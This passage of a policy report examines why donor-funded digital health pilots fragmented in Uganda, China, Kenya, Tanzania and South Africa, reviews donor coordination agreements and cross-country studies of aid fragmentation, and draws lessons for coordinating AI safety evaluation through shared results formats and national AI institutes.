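The shared systems proved useful in the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Harnessing digital technology for COVID-19 response in Uganda*, Ndejjo, Kabwama and colleagues (2023) describe how clinics sent rapid-test results to the ministry through mTrac or an online form. The country's electronic disease surveillance system ran on DHIS2, and developers added a module for screening travellers at the border. But the 20 officials and health workers interviewed for the study also described tools that didn't work together and led people to duplicate one another's work. This kind of policy seems hard to enforce in an emergency, because few officials will refuse help during an epidemic because it uses the wrong data format.

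In May 2023 the ministry launched another strategy and again called for an end to pilots. Clare Ashaba's ICTworks article *Moving From e-Chaos to Uganda’s New Digital Health Strategy* (2023) reports that Uganda had piloted more than 50 innovations over the previous decade, many of them now redundant. Partners were still reluctant to connect their work to national systems. Ashaba doubts that the new call will change much, because the government had already declared one moratorium. The launch also came late, with about two years left in the five-year plan behind it, the Uganda Ministry of Health's *The Uganda Health Information and Digital Health Strategic Plan 2020/21-2024/25* (2021).

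Ashaba's article also describes a different kind of fragmentation from the one on the 2010 map. Systems for disease surveillance, HIV, tuberculosis and malaria had each grown and matured on separate funding and become isolated stores of data. They had lasted beyond the pilot stage, avoiding pilotitis, but still could not share data with each other. Getting pilots to grow therefore does not by itself end fragmentation.

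Aid cuts may now do more to merge these systems than either appeal did. External health funding dropped sharply in 2025. Nkosi (2026) reports in *Uganda moves HIV and TB care into routine clinics* that the ministry issued a directive that February to bring HIV, tuberculosis and other disease programmes into routine services. In December it published three policy documents on how to reorganise services up to 2030. Merging the programmes weakens the case for separate software, but the cuts also leave less money to maintain any software.

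On 31 March 2026 the ministry took over 16 digital health platforms from Makerere University's School of Public Health, including systems for medical records, HIV surveillance, outbreak tracking and medicine stocks. Matege (2026), in *Ministry of Health Takes Over National Digital Health Systems from Makerere University*, puts American investment in them at $103.8 million over 15 years, about 23 times the start-up cost of mTrac. The programme began in 2010, so it ran before, during and after the moratorium. The handover also included 725 servers, more than 4,700 computers and other devices, and solar power for nearly 800 health facilities. Officials credit the programme with raising reporting rates from 58% in 2020 to 98% in 2025 and the coverage of electronic medical records to over 86%.

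Uganda's platforms outlived the grant, at least on the day of the handover, and this is the strongest evidence that the country has escaped the usual fate of donor projects. But the remedy took more than a moratorium, which costs almost nothing to announce. Uganda's national systems relied on 15 years of steady foreign money, and the government has only just begun to find out whether it can run them without that money.

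Coverage figures can also miss problems in daily use. At a public meeting in Kiryandongo district in September 2026, patients and staff complained about long queues while health workers entered data on too few computers. Godfrey Kisembo, the superintendent of Kiryandongo General Hospital, praised electronic records for making it easier to track services and medicines, but said that everything stops when the power goes out. In *Kiryandongo health facilities struggle with EMR system*, Gucwaki (2026) found similar complaints at four facilities in the district.

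Uganda also still runs pilots and has not settled on one records system. In June 2026 the ministry was trying out daily reporting on mothers and newborns in three districts, according to allAfrica's *Health Ministry Launches Real-Time Digital System to Track Maternal, Newborn Deaths* (2026). The research partnership MUWRP (2026) says it has connected its own records system, ClinicMasterMOH, to DHIS2 and the national data warehouse, and has given the ministry the source code. A foreign partner with its own software was typical of the problem in 2012, but this arrangement looks more like what the moratorium's conditions were meant to produce, although the account is MUWRP's own.

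### China's fast system and its double entry

China had more money than Uganda and a more urgent reason to act. When SARS broke out in late 2002, provincial governments needed the health ministry's permission to announce an epidemic, and local governments had no legal duty to report cases that doctors were diagnosing as atypical pneumonia. After the outbreak, the central government changed the reporting rules and built one national system for infectious diseases.

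Clinics previously sent case reports to a local disease control centre, which prepared monthly summaries for the national level. Under the new system, a facility enters each case of 37 notifiable diseases directly into a central database within 24 hours of diagnosis. Officials can see clusters of cases on a map and immediately look up the patients' ages and occupations.

By the end of 2010, some 68,000 facilities were using China's system, including 97% of hospitals at county level and above. Investment totalled about $100 million, or roughly $1,500 per facility, not far from mTrac's $1,000. *Beyond pilotitis* cites reports that the average reporting time fell by 90% and the number of complete reports rose by a third. One of the paper's authors works for China's disease control centre, which runs the system, so the caution about UNICEF's role in Uganda applies here too.

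China set up its national system quickly, but this created extra work for doctors. Chinese hospitals have a lot of autonomy, and each had chosen record software to suit its own needs. Connecting the national system to all of these programs would have required long negotiations, and the government wanted results quickly, so it gave hospitals a separate standard program. A doctor who diagnoses a notifiable disease has to pass the details to the colleague who operates that program, and then enter the same details and more into the hospital's own records.

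The two sets of records are also hard to match afterwards. The national report includes each citizen's identity number. Hospital software usually has a field for that number too, but staff often leave it blank because the hospital files patients under an internal code. More than a decade after SARS, the systems were still separate.

China later added a tuberculosis system, which exchanges data with the national disease database but not with the hospitals' own software. It tracks patients from when tuberculosis is first suspected to the end of treatment, and in its first three years the number of referred patients who got a diagnosis rose by more than 150%. But clinic staff in one county couldn't see records from another, which was a serious gap because treatment takes months and China has over 200 million internal migrants.

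Uganda's mTrac worked with existing forms and left improving them for later, while China replaced a failed reporting system and postponed connecting the new one to hospital software. China's choice is easy to defend, since waiting for hospital software vendors would have caused delays during an epidemic. But the postponed work did not get easier, and *Beyond pilotitis* concludes that it may be far simpler to design systems to exchange data from the outset.

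### Ten systems in one Kenyan county

Kenya's government wrote standards for electronic records, a framework for connecting health systems, a national strategy and, more recently, a framework for patient identification numbers. For *Missed opportunities for digital health data use in healthcare decision-making* (2025), Chepkirui, Dellicour and colleagues surveyed 112 of the 350 health facilities in Homa Bay county between June 2022 and October 2023 to see what clinics actually had. They also interviewed 33 officials, health workers and other specialists.

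The 112 facilities studied had ten digital systems among them, nine in active use. The most common, a national records system for HIV patients, was in 102 facilities (91%). The county's referral hospital had seven systems. Outside organisations, including religious ones, supported six of the nine active systems, the county supported two, and the national ministry supported one.

The 91% probably overstates how common the HIV system is. The survey included some facilities because they belonged to a malaria study and already had electronic records, and others because they handled more than 50 births a year. The share of the county's facilities with the HIV system is between 29%, if none of the other 238 facilities had it, and 97%, if all of them did.

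Kenya has had partial success with HIV records. Competing systems were common from 2011, but one national standard has since replaced them. Large HIV donors had the money and motive to make this happen. Most other patients still have paper records. A pregnant woman with HIV may have an electronic record in one room of a clinic and a handwritten one in the next, and without a universal patient number, staff cannot easily link the two.

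Staff named unreliable internet as the biggest obstacle to using the data, and also cited power cuts, staff turnover and heavy workloads. A common data format would not help with any of these. Kenya had run a small pilot in which connected systems improved HIV data and automated the reporting, but it had not managed to repeat this on a large scale, which shows that interoperability projects can also stall at the pilot stage.

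### Tanzania and South Africa: plans, exchanges and standards

Tanzania's digital health projects were as scattered as Uganda's. A reader of McCann's article reported from Tanzania that one health centre sometimes hosted two phone trials for different programmes. Tanzania's coordinator tolerated a variety of projects as long as the organisers kept the ministry informed, and a working group met to exchange news. Some promising programmes still ended after their test phase because they used proprietary software that nobody was willing or able to buy.

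The government later moved from tracking projects to planning them. *Formal and informal digital health in Tanzania* (Isangula, Leo and Kengia, 2026) describes a national blueprint meant to reduce duplication and an investment road map for 2017 to 2023 that tied spending on data systems to specific improvements in services. Between 2014 and 2019, a national partnership also built an exchange layer, software that passes data between systems that remain separate. The layer reduces the number of connections needed, just as a common format for AI test results reduces the number of converters. The partnership reported better access to data and less time spent collecting it, and Tanzanian officials now manage the exchange.

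This approach avoids a fight between the government and donors, since nobody has to give up their software, but it is slower to reach clinics. The 2019 national strategy still described many systems running in parallel with little coordination. In October 2026, The Citizen ran the headline *Government connects 222 public health facilities to digital records system*. SMS for Life had reached far more facilities by 2011, though connecting a clinic's full records takes much more equipment and training than sending a weekly text message.

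Isangula and colleagues worry more about activity outside the plans' reach. Patients increasingly seek diagnoses and medicines through social media and messaging apps, often from people whose credentials nobody has checked. A ministry can require a donor's project to use the national exchange, but it has much less influence over people giving medical advice by text.

South Africa has relied more on laws and standards. For *Governing digital health transformation in South Africa*, Msomi and Marutha (2026) interviewed information and technology managers in six provincial health departments. They found that the laws and national standards were comprehensive, but provinces applied them unevenly, and many systems were still not connected to each other. Provinces also differed in skills, infrastructure and how they bought software. They conclude that the country has enough rules but lacks the capacity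 to carry them out.

Rwanda may have had a review system before Uganda did. Another of McCann's readers commented in 2012 that all new projects in Rwanda were supposed to go before a steering group. Without a record of the group's decisions, that comment is not enough to judge whether the system worked.

### One platform or one data format

McCann's defence of the moratorium started an argument about what a government should require. One reader, Jeff Takle, thought the ministry should set standards for health data and let each project choose its own devices and applications. He argued that donors would always want some control over the information they paid for, and that a village volunteer and a national planner need different screens. Every attempt he knew of to make one collection program serve everyone had failed. Jim Barrington agreed, and warned that rules about devices and software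 would block new ideas. He was apparently the Novartis manager behind SMS for Life, which did much the same job as mTrac and would have suffered under a rule that favoured one application.

A reply that seems to come from McCann narrowed the disagreement. It said that projects could collect data with other software, and could hand out iPads to do so, as long as the software could send the data to DHIS2, the national database. The reply also conceded that DHIS2 was not yet equipped for collecting data in rural Uganda. mTrac worked this way, collecting data by text message and sending it to DHIS2.

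When a country requires projects to use one database, officials can check compliance by looking at whether the data arrives. A project that only has to follow published standards can meet them in every technical detail and still have nowhere to send its data, or use its own definition of a stock-out. But a single database ties every project to one piece of software, and *Beyond pilotitis* reports that worthwhile upgrades in Uganda threatened to break the links between systems. A failure in a shared service also affects everyone who uses it. A ransomware attack on South Africa's national laboratory service in 2024 delayed test results, and Msomi and Marutha blame the incident on weak governance and security.

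The most serious complaint in the thread concerns a remote district in another, unnamed East African country. Its health workers were using a regional information system very effectively when the central ministry required every province to adopt DHIS2, before the ministry was ready to support them. The district had to replace its system with one that was unfinished, full of bugs and unfamiliar to the staff. The writer, who had worked with the district, claimed no financial interest in either system. This is one anonymous story, but national statistics would miss the harm it describes, because the ministry would record another province as connected.

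The ministry could have avoided much of that harm by letting the district keep its system until that system could send data to DHIS2, or until DHIS2 did the same job at least as well. A rule that specifies where data must arrive, rather than which program people must use, allows this. The timing of the rule matters as much as its wording, because even a mild rule does damage if it takes effect before the replacement works.

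AI evaluators face a similar choice between requiring one evaluation harness and requiring one results schema that any harness can fill. Uganda's rule, as the reply describes it, is closer to the second, but it also requires data to be sent to a specified destination. The databases of AI results provide a schema and a place to send results, but submission is voluntary.

### What each remedy needed from the government

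| Remedy | What the government had to supply |
|---|---|
| One national database (Uganda) | A firm choice of software, standard forms, and district staff who could check the data |
| Moratorium (Uganda) | Willingness to refuse donors, people to review projects, and a policy to replace the order |
| Compulsory disease reporting (China) | A law, about $100 million, and a permanent team of programmers and medical advisers |
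| One records system for HIV (Kenya) | Agreement on a national standard, with partners doing much of the work in clinics |
| Investment plan and data exchange (Tanzania) | A plan specific enough to guide spending, and officials able to run the exchange |
| Laws and standards (South Africa) | Provincial departments with the skills and equipment to apply them |

Authority was rarely enough. Uganda's ministry could stop a project with a letter, but it lacked the specialists to manage what replaced the pilots, and its supporters had to press for a new Division of Health Information with suitable staff. Clinics also needed skilled staff. *Beyond pilotitis* cites a study of health information staff in South Africa, where DHIS software had been in use since the 1990s. About 64% had poor numerical skills, and only 22% scored above 50% on a competence test.

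Governments also had the least authority over organisations they didn't pay. Private clinics in Uganda reported at well below the average national rate because the ministry had little to offer or threaten them with. Chinese hospitals were legally required to report but faced little risk of a penalty if they didn't. Jiangsu province in China paid health workers for each malaria case they reported, and the data reportedly improved a good deal. *Beyond pilotitis* suggests going further, by having insurers reimburse a hospital for treating a notifiable disease only if they can find the patient in the national database. Reporting would then be a condition of income that hospitals already depend on.

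Some places reported well without such pressure because the data was useful to them. Ugandan districts with reporting rates above 90% used the figures to manage their own services, and Yumbe district had almost eliminated the stock-outs it could prevent by moving medicine between clinics. Good management could explain both the reporting and the results. In many districts with low reporting rates, though, clinics often ran out of medicine even when the district had the information it needed to act.

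## Donor agreements and cross-country studies of aid from many donors

Health ministries could refuse a badly planned digital project, but donors decided which projects to offer. Since the 1990s, donors have also tried to coordinate with one another through four main kinds of agreement.

| Agreement | What donors promised | Who checked | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector-wide health programmes and pooled funds, from the 1990s | To support one government plan, often through a shared account | The ministry and its donors, in joint reviews | Donors could stop paying, but governments had little hold over donors |
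| Paris Declaration, 2005 | To work through recipient countries' own plans and systems, and to divide up the work | The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries | Bad publicity |
| Principles for Digital Development, 2014 | To design tools with their users, reuse existing ones and plan for upkeep | Nobody in general, though some funders check their own applicants | Loss of a grant, where a funder makes the principles a condition |
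| Principles of Donor Alignment for Digital Health, 2018 | To fund national digital health plans and shared software | The donors themselves | None |

### The Paris Declaration and its one target

More than 100 donors and developing countries signed the Paris Declaration, which covered all kinds of aid. Carlitz and Ziaja (2021), in *Dissecting Aid Fragmentation*, count 56 commitments in it. The commitments were grouped under five principles: recipient countries should lead, donors should use those countries' systems, donors should coordinate with one another, everyone should manage for results, and both sides should be accountable for what they did. Thirteen of the commitments had measurable targets for 2010.

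Masader's *Aid Effectiveness 2005-2010* (2012) counts the signatories' promise to hold one another to account through these targets among the declaration's distinguishing features. The declaration was checked much more seriously than most international pledges are. The OECD ran surveys in 2006, 2008 and 2011, and 78 countries and territories volunteered for the last one.

The donors and governments met one of the thirteen targets. Brookings' *It's Complicated* calls this grim even by the standards of global development. That target concerned coordinated support for building up countries' skills and institutions, and the Center for Global Development described it as a commitment by donors to talk more to each other. Counting targets is a crude measure, since a donor that got most of the way to a target scores the same as one that did nothing. But OECD's *Aid Effectiveness 2011* (2011) also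 concludes that recipient governments appear to have gone further in keeping their promises than donors did. This would be expected if the governments feared losing money and the donors had nothing to lose.

Donors also differed greatly in how many targets they met. InDepthNews' *Aid Effectiveness Falls Short of Commitments* reports that Denmark met seven of its targets, Ireland six, Britain three and the United States one. The targets were therefore achievable, and the United States, the largest donor, was among the worst performers.

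Meanwhile the number of donors kept growing. According to Carlitz and Ziaja, the average recipient country had 9 government donors in 1995 and 19 in 2013, or 12 and 30 counting international bodies such as the World Bank. Some of that growth came before 2005, but the declaration clearly didn't reverse it. Nigeria shows how little a coordination structure can achieve on its own. It had a national health plan, a forum for donors and officials, and an exercise that assigned donors to different parts of the country. Carlitz and Ziaja cite one later assessment that called aid coordination there "dismal" and another that found donors still duplicating work.

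### Pooled money

Sector-wide programmes are older than the Paris Declaration. In such a programme, the ministry writes one plan and one budget for health, and the donors agree to support it and review progress together. Some donors also pay into a shared account, or pooled fund, which the ministry spends under one set of rules. A ministry that reports quarterly to three separate donors writes twelve reports a year, but it can write four if they pool their money.

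A donor gives up more by pooling its funds than by endorsing a statement of principles, because it can no longer say that it paid for a particular clinic or application. This loss of credit and control, which is the one in the isolation game, probably explains why pooling stayed a minority practice. In 2010, less than half of aid went through common arrangements of this kind, against a Paris target of two-thirds.

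There is some evidence that donor agreements help. In Cambodia, infant mortality did not depend on how fragmented a province's aid was, but provinces did better where donors used common arrangements. That suggests the number of donors matters less than whether they work through the same system.

Pooled funds have their own weakness, since all the money can stop at once. In 2009 Sweden and the Netherlands suspended health aid to Zambia after investigators found that health ministry officials had embezzled funds. The donors had good reason to act, but clinics uninvolved in the theft depended on the same account.

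### The Principles for Digital Development

Fifty-four organisations initially endorsed the Principles for Digital Development in 2014, and 315 had done so by 2024. The principles are advice to understand what already exists in a country before building anything, to use open standards, and to design for a larger scale than the pilot. Endorsers don't have to report anything or drop projects that break the principles.

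*A Retrospective on the First 10 Years of the Principles* (Mulobi and Sutton, 2025) is the most detailed account of what followed. Mulobi and Sutton work for the Digital Impact Alliance, which has looked after the principles since 2016, so they are partly assessing their own employer. They call the principles "a transformative force in development practice", but the uptake they report is modest. Between 2021 and 2024 they recorded 114 downloads of training material and 15 organisations reporting implementation. If all 15 had endorsed the principles, they would make up less than 5% of endorsers. There were also 929 downloads of the toolkits and guides, but downloads don't show whether anyone changed a project.

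Mulobi and Sutton also surveyed 34 organisations. About half showed tangible changes in how they worked, and 96% would recommend the principles to others. However, only 20 of the 34 had formally endorsed the principles, about 6% of the 315 endorsers. Mulobi and Sutton acknowledge that the respondents had chosen to take part and were more active than most. They also lacked information on adoption beyond the stories they collected, and after ten years nobody knows how many of the endorsers do anything differently.

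The true figure could be higher than the records suggest. GIZ, the German development agency, had written internal guidance on each principle and held regular meetings about them, largely without the Digital Impact Alliance knowing. The chief executive of IntelliSoft, a Nairobi software company that advised Kenya's health ministry, says the principles influenced the wording of the country's Digital Health Act of 2023. That could be their most important effect, since a law binds even projects whose funders never endorsed the principles. But the evidence for this influence is the chief executive's word, and the survey of Homa Bay county shows that practice in Kenyan clinics can differ greatly from Kenyan rules.

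Fingo, an umbrella group of about 260 Finnish charities, requires funding applicants to explain how they will follow the principles. This puts some pressure on applicants to follow them, but it also gives applicants a reason to claim that they will, and Fingo has trouble telling real use from superficial compliance. An AI funder that asked grantees to promise "comparable results" would have the same trouble. It would do better to ask for a file in a named format, because it could check whether the file arrived.

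### Donors admit their part

The 2018 agreement dealt with donors' own behaviour. Representatives of eleven funders, including the Gates Foundation, USAID (then the main American aid agency) and Norway's aid agency Norad, began meeting in mid-2017 and had a first draft in January 2018 and a final text in May. In Healthy DEvelopments' *WHS 2018* (2018), an account of the launch in Berlin that October, the donors concede that they had often been part of the problem. Andrew Likaka of Malawi's health ministry told the audience that his country had about 40 mobile health projects, "yet they are not talking to one another". *Introducing the Principles of Donor Alignment for Digital Health* (Vota, 2018) mentions a survey that found more than 120 software systems in Tanzania.

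The text has ten principles. As Global Financing Facility's *Principles of Donor Alignment for Digital Health* (2018) sets them out, the first five describe how donors will behave:

- They will align their investments with national digital health strategies.
- They will favour plans that use "digital global goods", meaning software that many countries can adapt, and avoid custom-built systems.
- They will work out early what a system will cost to run and maintain in the long term.
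- They will track their investments and results openly.
- They will improve their own technical skills.

The other five describe what donors will fund, including national strategies, systems suited to a country's current stage of development, local staff who can run them, and networks for sharing experience.

As written, the principles are a good answer to pilotitis. The third covers upkeep, which many earlier agreements left out, and in the fifth the donors admit that ignorance in their own offices was part of the problem. But a donor could follow the principles quite loosely, because they contain no numbers or deadlines and set no minimum share of a donor's digital spending that must fit the national strategy. Thirty organisations, including most of the large health funders, had endorsed them by the launch. Such support may be easier to get for a text that commits nobody to a figure.

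The donors seem to have noticed the gap. Wilton Park's *Digital health investments* describes a later meeting held to identify up to ten essential activities, pick three for the coming year and decide how to measure success. Vota wanted the organisations that carry out projects to enforce the principles by telling donors when a planned project duplicated an existing platform or could not exchange data with government systems. That is a lot to ask, because these organisations depend on the same donors for income.

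It is hard to say what the 2018 principles changed, because they had no equivalent of the Paris surveys. Some funding did follow the principles. Several donors, including the Gates Foundation, jointly funded Digital Square, an initiative to strengthen shared software, and the foundation backed programmes in Ethiopia, Malawi and Tanzania that were meant to follow national priorities. Yet five years after the principles were launched, Uganda's partners were still reluctant to connect their work to national systems. Without surveys like those in Paris, which showed that donors had failed, signatories can go on believing that an agreement works.

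### How to calculate fragmentation

To find out whether having many donors does any harm, researchers first need a measure. The simplest is the number of donors. Another is a fragmentation index, which also takes into account how much each one gives:

*F* = 1 − (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

Here *s*₁ is the first donor's share of the aid, *s*₂ the second's, and so on. Suppose three donors provide 50%, 30% and 20% of a country's health aid. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38, so *F* is 0.62. Dreher, Gehring and Michaelowa explain this kind of index in *Aid fragmentation and aid effectiveness* in terms of the chance that two dollars of aid come from the same donor. In the example that chance is 38%, so the chance that they come from different donors, which is *F*, is 62%.

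| Shares of the three donors | Number of donors | Fragmentation index |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 3 | 0.19 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 3 | 0.62 |
| One-third each | 3 | 0.67 |

A country can therefore have many donors but little fragmentation by this measure, if one donor pays for nearly everything. Two studies may seem to disagree only because they measured different things.

Neither number shows whether the donors' projects fit together. If the three donors in the middle row paid into a pooled fund, the index would still be 0.62, although the ministry would have one budget and one set of reports. If a single donor paid for five incompatible applications, the index would be zero. The cross-country studies are about fragmented funding, and fragmented systems are only one possible result of it.

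### Why many donors might weaken a government

The best-known study, *Donor fragmentation and bureaucratic quality in aid recipients* (Knack and Rahman, 2004), models a donor that can hire administrators away from the government to manage its own projects. This gives the donor's project a capable manager who is then unavailable to every other project in the country.

For example, suppose hiring one official adds 5 units of value to the donor's project and takes a total of 10 units from the country's other projects. A donor that runs 20% of those other projects loses 2 units on them, for a net gain of 3, so it hires the official. A donor that runs 80% of them would lose 8 units, for a net loss of 3, so it doesn't. The smaller donor might also decide not to hire if it cared about other donors' projects. If it gave their losses half the weight of its own, it would count a loss of 2 + 4 = 6 units,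 which is more than the 5 it would gain.

Knack and Rahman tested the model on an index of the quality of government administration from 1982 to 2001. Quality declined where aid was more fragmented, as the model predicts. It also declined where a smaller share of aid came from international bodies. Knack and Rahman use that share as a proxy for how much donors care about one another's success, but the proxy is loose because the World Bank and a national aid agency differ in many other ways.

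Carlitz and Ziaja cite a study by Djankov and colleagues of 112 countries from 1960 to 1999, which found that where there were more donors, aid did less for economic growth and corruption was worse. By contrast, Dreher, Gehring and Michaelowa report few negative effects of having many donors on growth, school enrolment or the quality of administration, except in countries whose governments lack administrative capacity. That exception matters for digital health because the countries with the most pilots were often short of engineers and data staff. If only two people in a ministry understand databases, they can't attend ten donors' planning meetings and also run the database.

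### Does it affect children's survival?

Health is a harder test for critics of fragmentation because it has many donors and a long record of improvement. *Aid fragmentation or aid pluralism?* (Han and Koenig-Archibugi, 2015), *Cross-Country Analysis on Donor Proliferation*, and a study by Carlitz and Ziaja compare the number of health donors across countries.

| Study | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
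| Han and Koenig-Archibugi | 110 countries, 1990–2010 | Children survive best in countries with a moderate number of donors |
| *Cross-Country Analysis on Donor Proliferation* | 139 countries, 1995–2010 | No statistically significant link with health services or health |
| Carlitz and Ziaja | 152 countries, 1995–2014 | Each extra donor goes with about one fewer child death, apparently per 1,000 births |

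None of the three studies finds that having more donors is always worse. Han and Koenig-Archibugi argue that several donors bring several points of view, which helps a government choose better policies, until the burden of dealing with them all outweighs the benefit. Their result could also explain why another study found no relationship. If countries with few donors and countries with many both do badly, a straight line fitted to the data may be flat.

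Carlitz and Ziaja compare each country with itself over successive three-year periods, adjusting for population, income, civil war and worldwide trends. They count only donors that committed at least $100,000 a year. They estimate 0.99 fewer deaths per extra donor (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 1.55), or 0.90 fewer when they also adjust for the amount of aid. Having more donors of governance aid, which pays for things like better tax offices, courts and civil society groups, was also associated with more effective government, but the difference was tiny. Ten extra donors were associated with a rise of about 0.1 on a scale that ran from −2.2 to 2.0.

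They then compared areas within two countries and found the opposite for health. In Sierra Leone, where each district had between 8 and 18 health donors, deaths of young children fell more slowly in districts with more donors. The same was true of Nigerian states, which had between 2 and 8, though the evidence there was weaker (*p* = 0.087). *Harmony or Cacophony?* (2024), the journal version of the paper, keeps both findings.

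The contrast may arise because donors bring useful ideas to a national ministry but compete for the same nurses and contractors in a district. Carlitz and Ziaja found some support for this in a survey of 4,100 Nigerian civil servants. The share of staff at federal medical centres who reported a lack of good contractors or consultants bidding for projects was under 20% in states with three health donors and almost 30% in states with eight. Staff in states with more donors also reported more pressure to change the location and design of projects.

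This evidence is thin because the health results come from only 16 medical centres. Carlitz and Ziaja checked twelve questions and found a significant link with three, when about one would be expected by chance at the 10% level they used. The survey also had no questions about donors, so they inferred the link with aid. Research they cite from Malawi suggests the opposite, as malaria fell in areas that had more donors.

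In *Aid Fragmentation and Corruption*, Child, Wright and Xiao (2021) used data on individual projects in Afghanistan and found that aid from a single donor reduced corruption, while aid from several donors in the same place reduced it much less. Perhaps no donor watched closely because they shared responsibility. It would be rash to generalise from a country at war, but the same problem could arise in a data system that five donors each partly fund.

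### Donors choose where to go

All of these studies have trouble separating the effects of donors from the reasons donors came. If donors are drawn to countries in trouble, countries with many donors will have bad results even when the aid works. Donors may instead prefer countries with capable governments, which would have good results even if the aid did nothing.

Rwanda and China had many donors funding governance and became better governed, whereas South Africa and Zimbabwe also had many and became worse governed. Few people would credit China's improvement to its number of donors. In Sierra Leone, donors may have gone to the districts where children were hardest to save. The mortality figures also cover the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, which could have slowed progress most in districts that happened to have many donors.

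In Knack and Rahman's case, worsening government could also be the cause of fragmentation rather than its result. A donor that sees a ministry deteriorating may stop giving it money and start its own project with its own staff, which makes aid more fragmented.

Researchers have partial remedies. Han and Koenig-Archibugi use the generalised method of moments, a statistical method that can draw on earlier values of the data to limit the problem of reverse causation. Carlitz and Ziaja test whether the number of donors in one period predicts results in the next. Comparing a country with itself over time removes the effect of anything permanent about it, such as its geography. None of these methods helps if a change, such as the appointment of a competent health minister, both attracts donors and saves children. Carlitz and Ziaja say they cannot establish strict causality.

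Better evidence would come from a case where donors arrived or left for reasons unrelated to the recipient country. Something close to that happened in 2025, but donors withdrew so much money at once that it is a better test of dependence on aid than of fragmentation.

### When the largest donor left

In January 2025 the new American administration paused foreign aid. In March Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, announced the end of 83% of USAID's programmes, and the agency stopped running aid on 1 July. USAID had been one of the main supporters of both sets of digital principles.

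The cuts affected data quickly. PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, had a reporting system separate from those of the countries where it worked. Before the cuts, the system was a good example of what a single strong donor can do. At the Berlin launch in 2018, David Stanton of USAID said nearly real-time data had helped PEPFAR treat more people every year on a budget that had not grown in a decade. In early 2025 officials took the system offline. It was built on DHIS2, as many ministries' own databases are, but this did little to help clinic managers whose figures were stored on an American server.

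USAID also ended the Demographic and Health Surveys, household surveys it had funded since 1984. Many poor countries don't register all births and deaths, so they relied on these surveys to know how many children were dying. The Gates Foundation later paid for some of the interrupted surveys to continue. Research like Carlitz and Ziaja's relies heavily on such surveys, so ending them also made the effects of the aid cuts harder to measure.

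The damage went well beyond American systems. When the World Health Organization asked its offices in 108 countries about the aid cuts that spring, more than 40% reported disruption to health information systems, including routine statistics, disease reporting and laboratory records. The figure does not measure how severe the disruption was, and other donors were also cutting aid.

These were established systems, not pilots. Several had run for decades with professional staff, and PEPFAR's was arguably among the best in global health. They failed because one government funded them and then decided to stop. Uganda's ministry was able to take over 16 American-funded platforms in 2026, whether through luck or better preparation.

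### What the new American agreements ask for

The State Department published a replacement policy, the *America First Global Health Strategy*, in September 2025. Under this policy, the United States signs multi-year agreements directly with governments. The United States keeps paying for medicines and front-line health workers at first, and the governments gradually take over the cost. The strategy also requires data systems that can detect outbreaks and track whether health programmes are working, and it calls for countries to take over functions that American contractors used to perform.

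Kenya signed the first agreement on 4 December 2025. Under it, the United States would provide up to $1.6 billion over five years, and Kenya would raise its own health spending by $850 million. In some ways this is what aid reformers had wanted since the Paris Declaration, because the money supports government systems and the government must pay for them by a set date.

But the agreement also called for sharing health data with the United States. A week after the signing, Kenya's High Court suspended that part while it considered a consumer group's complaint about patients' privacy. The dispute is about who controls a national system once a foreign government has paid for it. Small pilots rarely raised this question because nobody else wanted their data.

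Carlitz and Ziaja cite an argument by Gibson and colleagues that a recipient government has more negotiating power when it has more donors. Gibson and colleagues saw this as a problem, because donors who compete for projects supervise them less and corrupt officials find it easier to steal. But the same power also helps a government refuse a demand for its patients' records.

### Many funders or one

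Having many funders protects a system from the loss of any one of them only if the system can run on part of its budget. If a national database has a single donor with a 10% chance of leaving each year, it has a 10% chance of losing all its funding that year. With three equal donors, each with the same 10% chance of leaving and each deciding independently, the chance of losing all the funding in a given year falls to 0.1%, but the chance of losing at least a third of it rises to about 27%.

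| Funding | Chance that the database fails in a year |
|---|---|
| One donor | 10% |
| Three donors, and it needs all of their money | 27.1% |
| Three donors, and it can run on two-thirds of the money | 2.8% |

If one donor pays for the servers, another for the software and a third for the staff, and the database can't run without all three, it is almost three times as likely to fail as with one donor. If the donors instead pay into a common budget and the ministry knows what it would cut first, three donors are much safer than one. However, real donors aren't independent of each other. Britain, for example, announced a large cut to its own aid within weeks of the American freeze.

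Carlitz and Ziaja cite Gutting and Steinwand, who found that countries with more fragmented aid were less likely to suffer political upheaval after a sudden loss of aid. This finding is about countries rather than databases, but the reasoning is similar.

A single donor can still be the better choice when a system needs years of steady work. Norad has supported DHIS2 since 1994, and by 2018 more than 70 countries used it. A series of three-year grants from different donors might never have produced it. DHIS2 also depended less on its funder's decisions than PEPFAR's reporting system did, because ministries ran their own copies. If Norad had stopped paying, updates would have slowed, but Uganda would have kept its data.

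On this evidence, the number of funders was probably not the main problem in digital health. Having many funders did more harm where the host government was weak and each funder brought its own system, but it also did some good by spreading risk and ideas. Parts of AI safety evaluation may face the opposite danger of relying too heavily on one funder. The British government is the main funder of Inspect. If that money stopped, other groups could keep using and repairing their copies of the code, but they could not as easily replace the AI Security Institute's staff or its access to models before release.

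## Government attempts to coordinate AI safety evaluation

Most government attempts to coordinate AI safety tests rely on voluntary cooperation, as the donors' agreements on digital health did. The attempts take five forms: written guidance, free software, binding rules, outside auditors and proposals for a single standards body. Few are more than two years old and some have deadlines that haven't arrived, so their terms are easier to judge than their results.

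### Guidance from the network of institutes

The network of national AI institutes that ran the joint testing exercises has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The announcement is mostly about trust, adoption and jobs, and it uses the word "safety" only in the network's old name.

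The members also have national aims. The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part to advance practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Countries with different values can agree on how to log a test but may find it harder to agree on which harms to test for.

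CAISI published the first detailed text, the draft NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. It covers automated benchmarks, which software or another AI model can grade. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary, and NIST took comments until 31 March. The network's guidance, published in July, still linked to this first draft.

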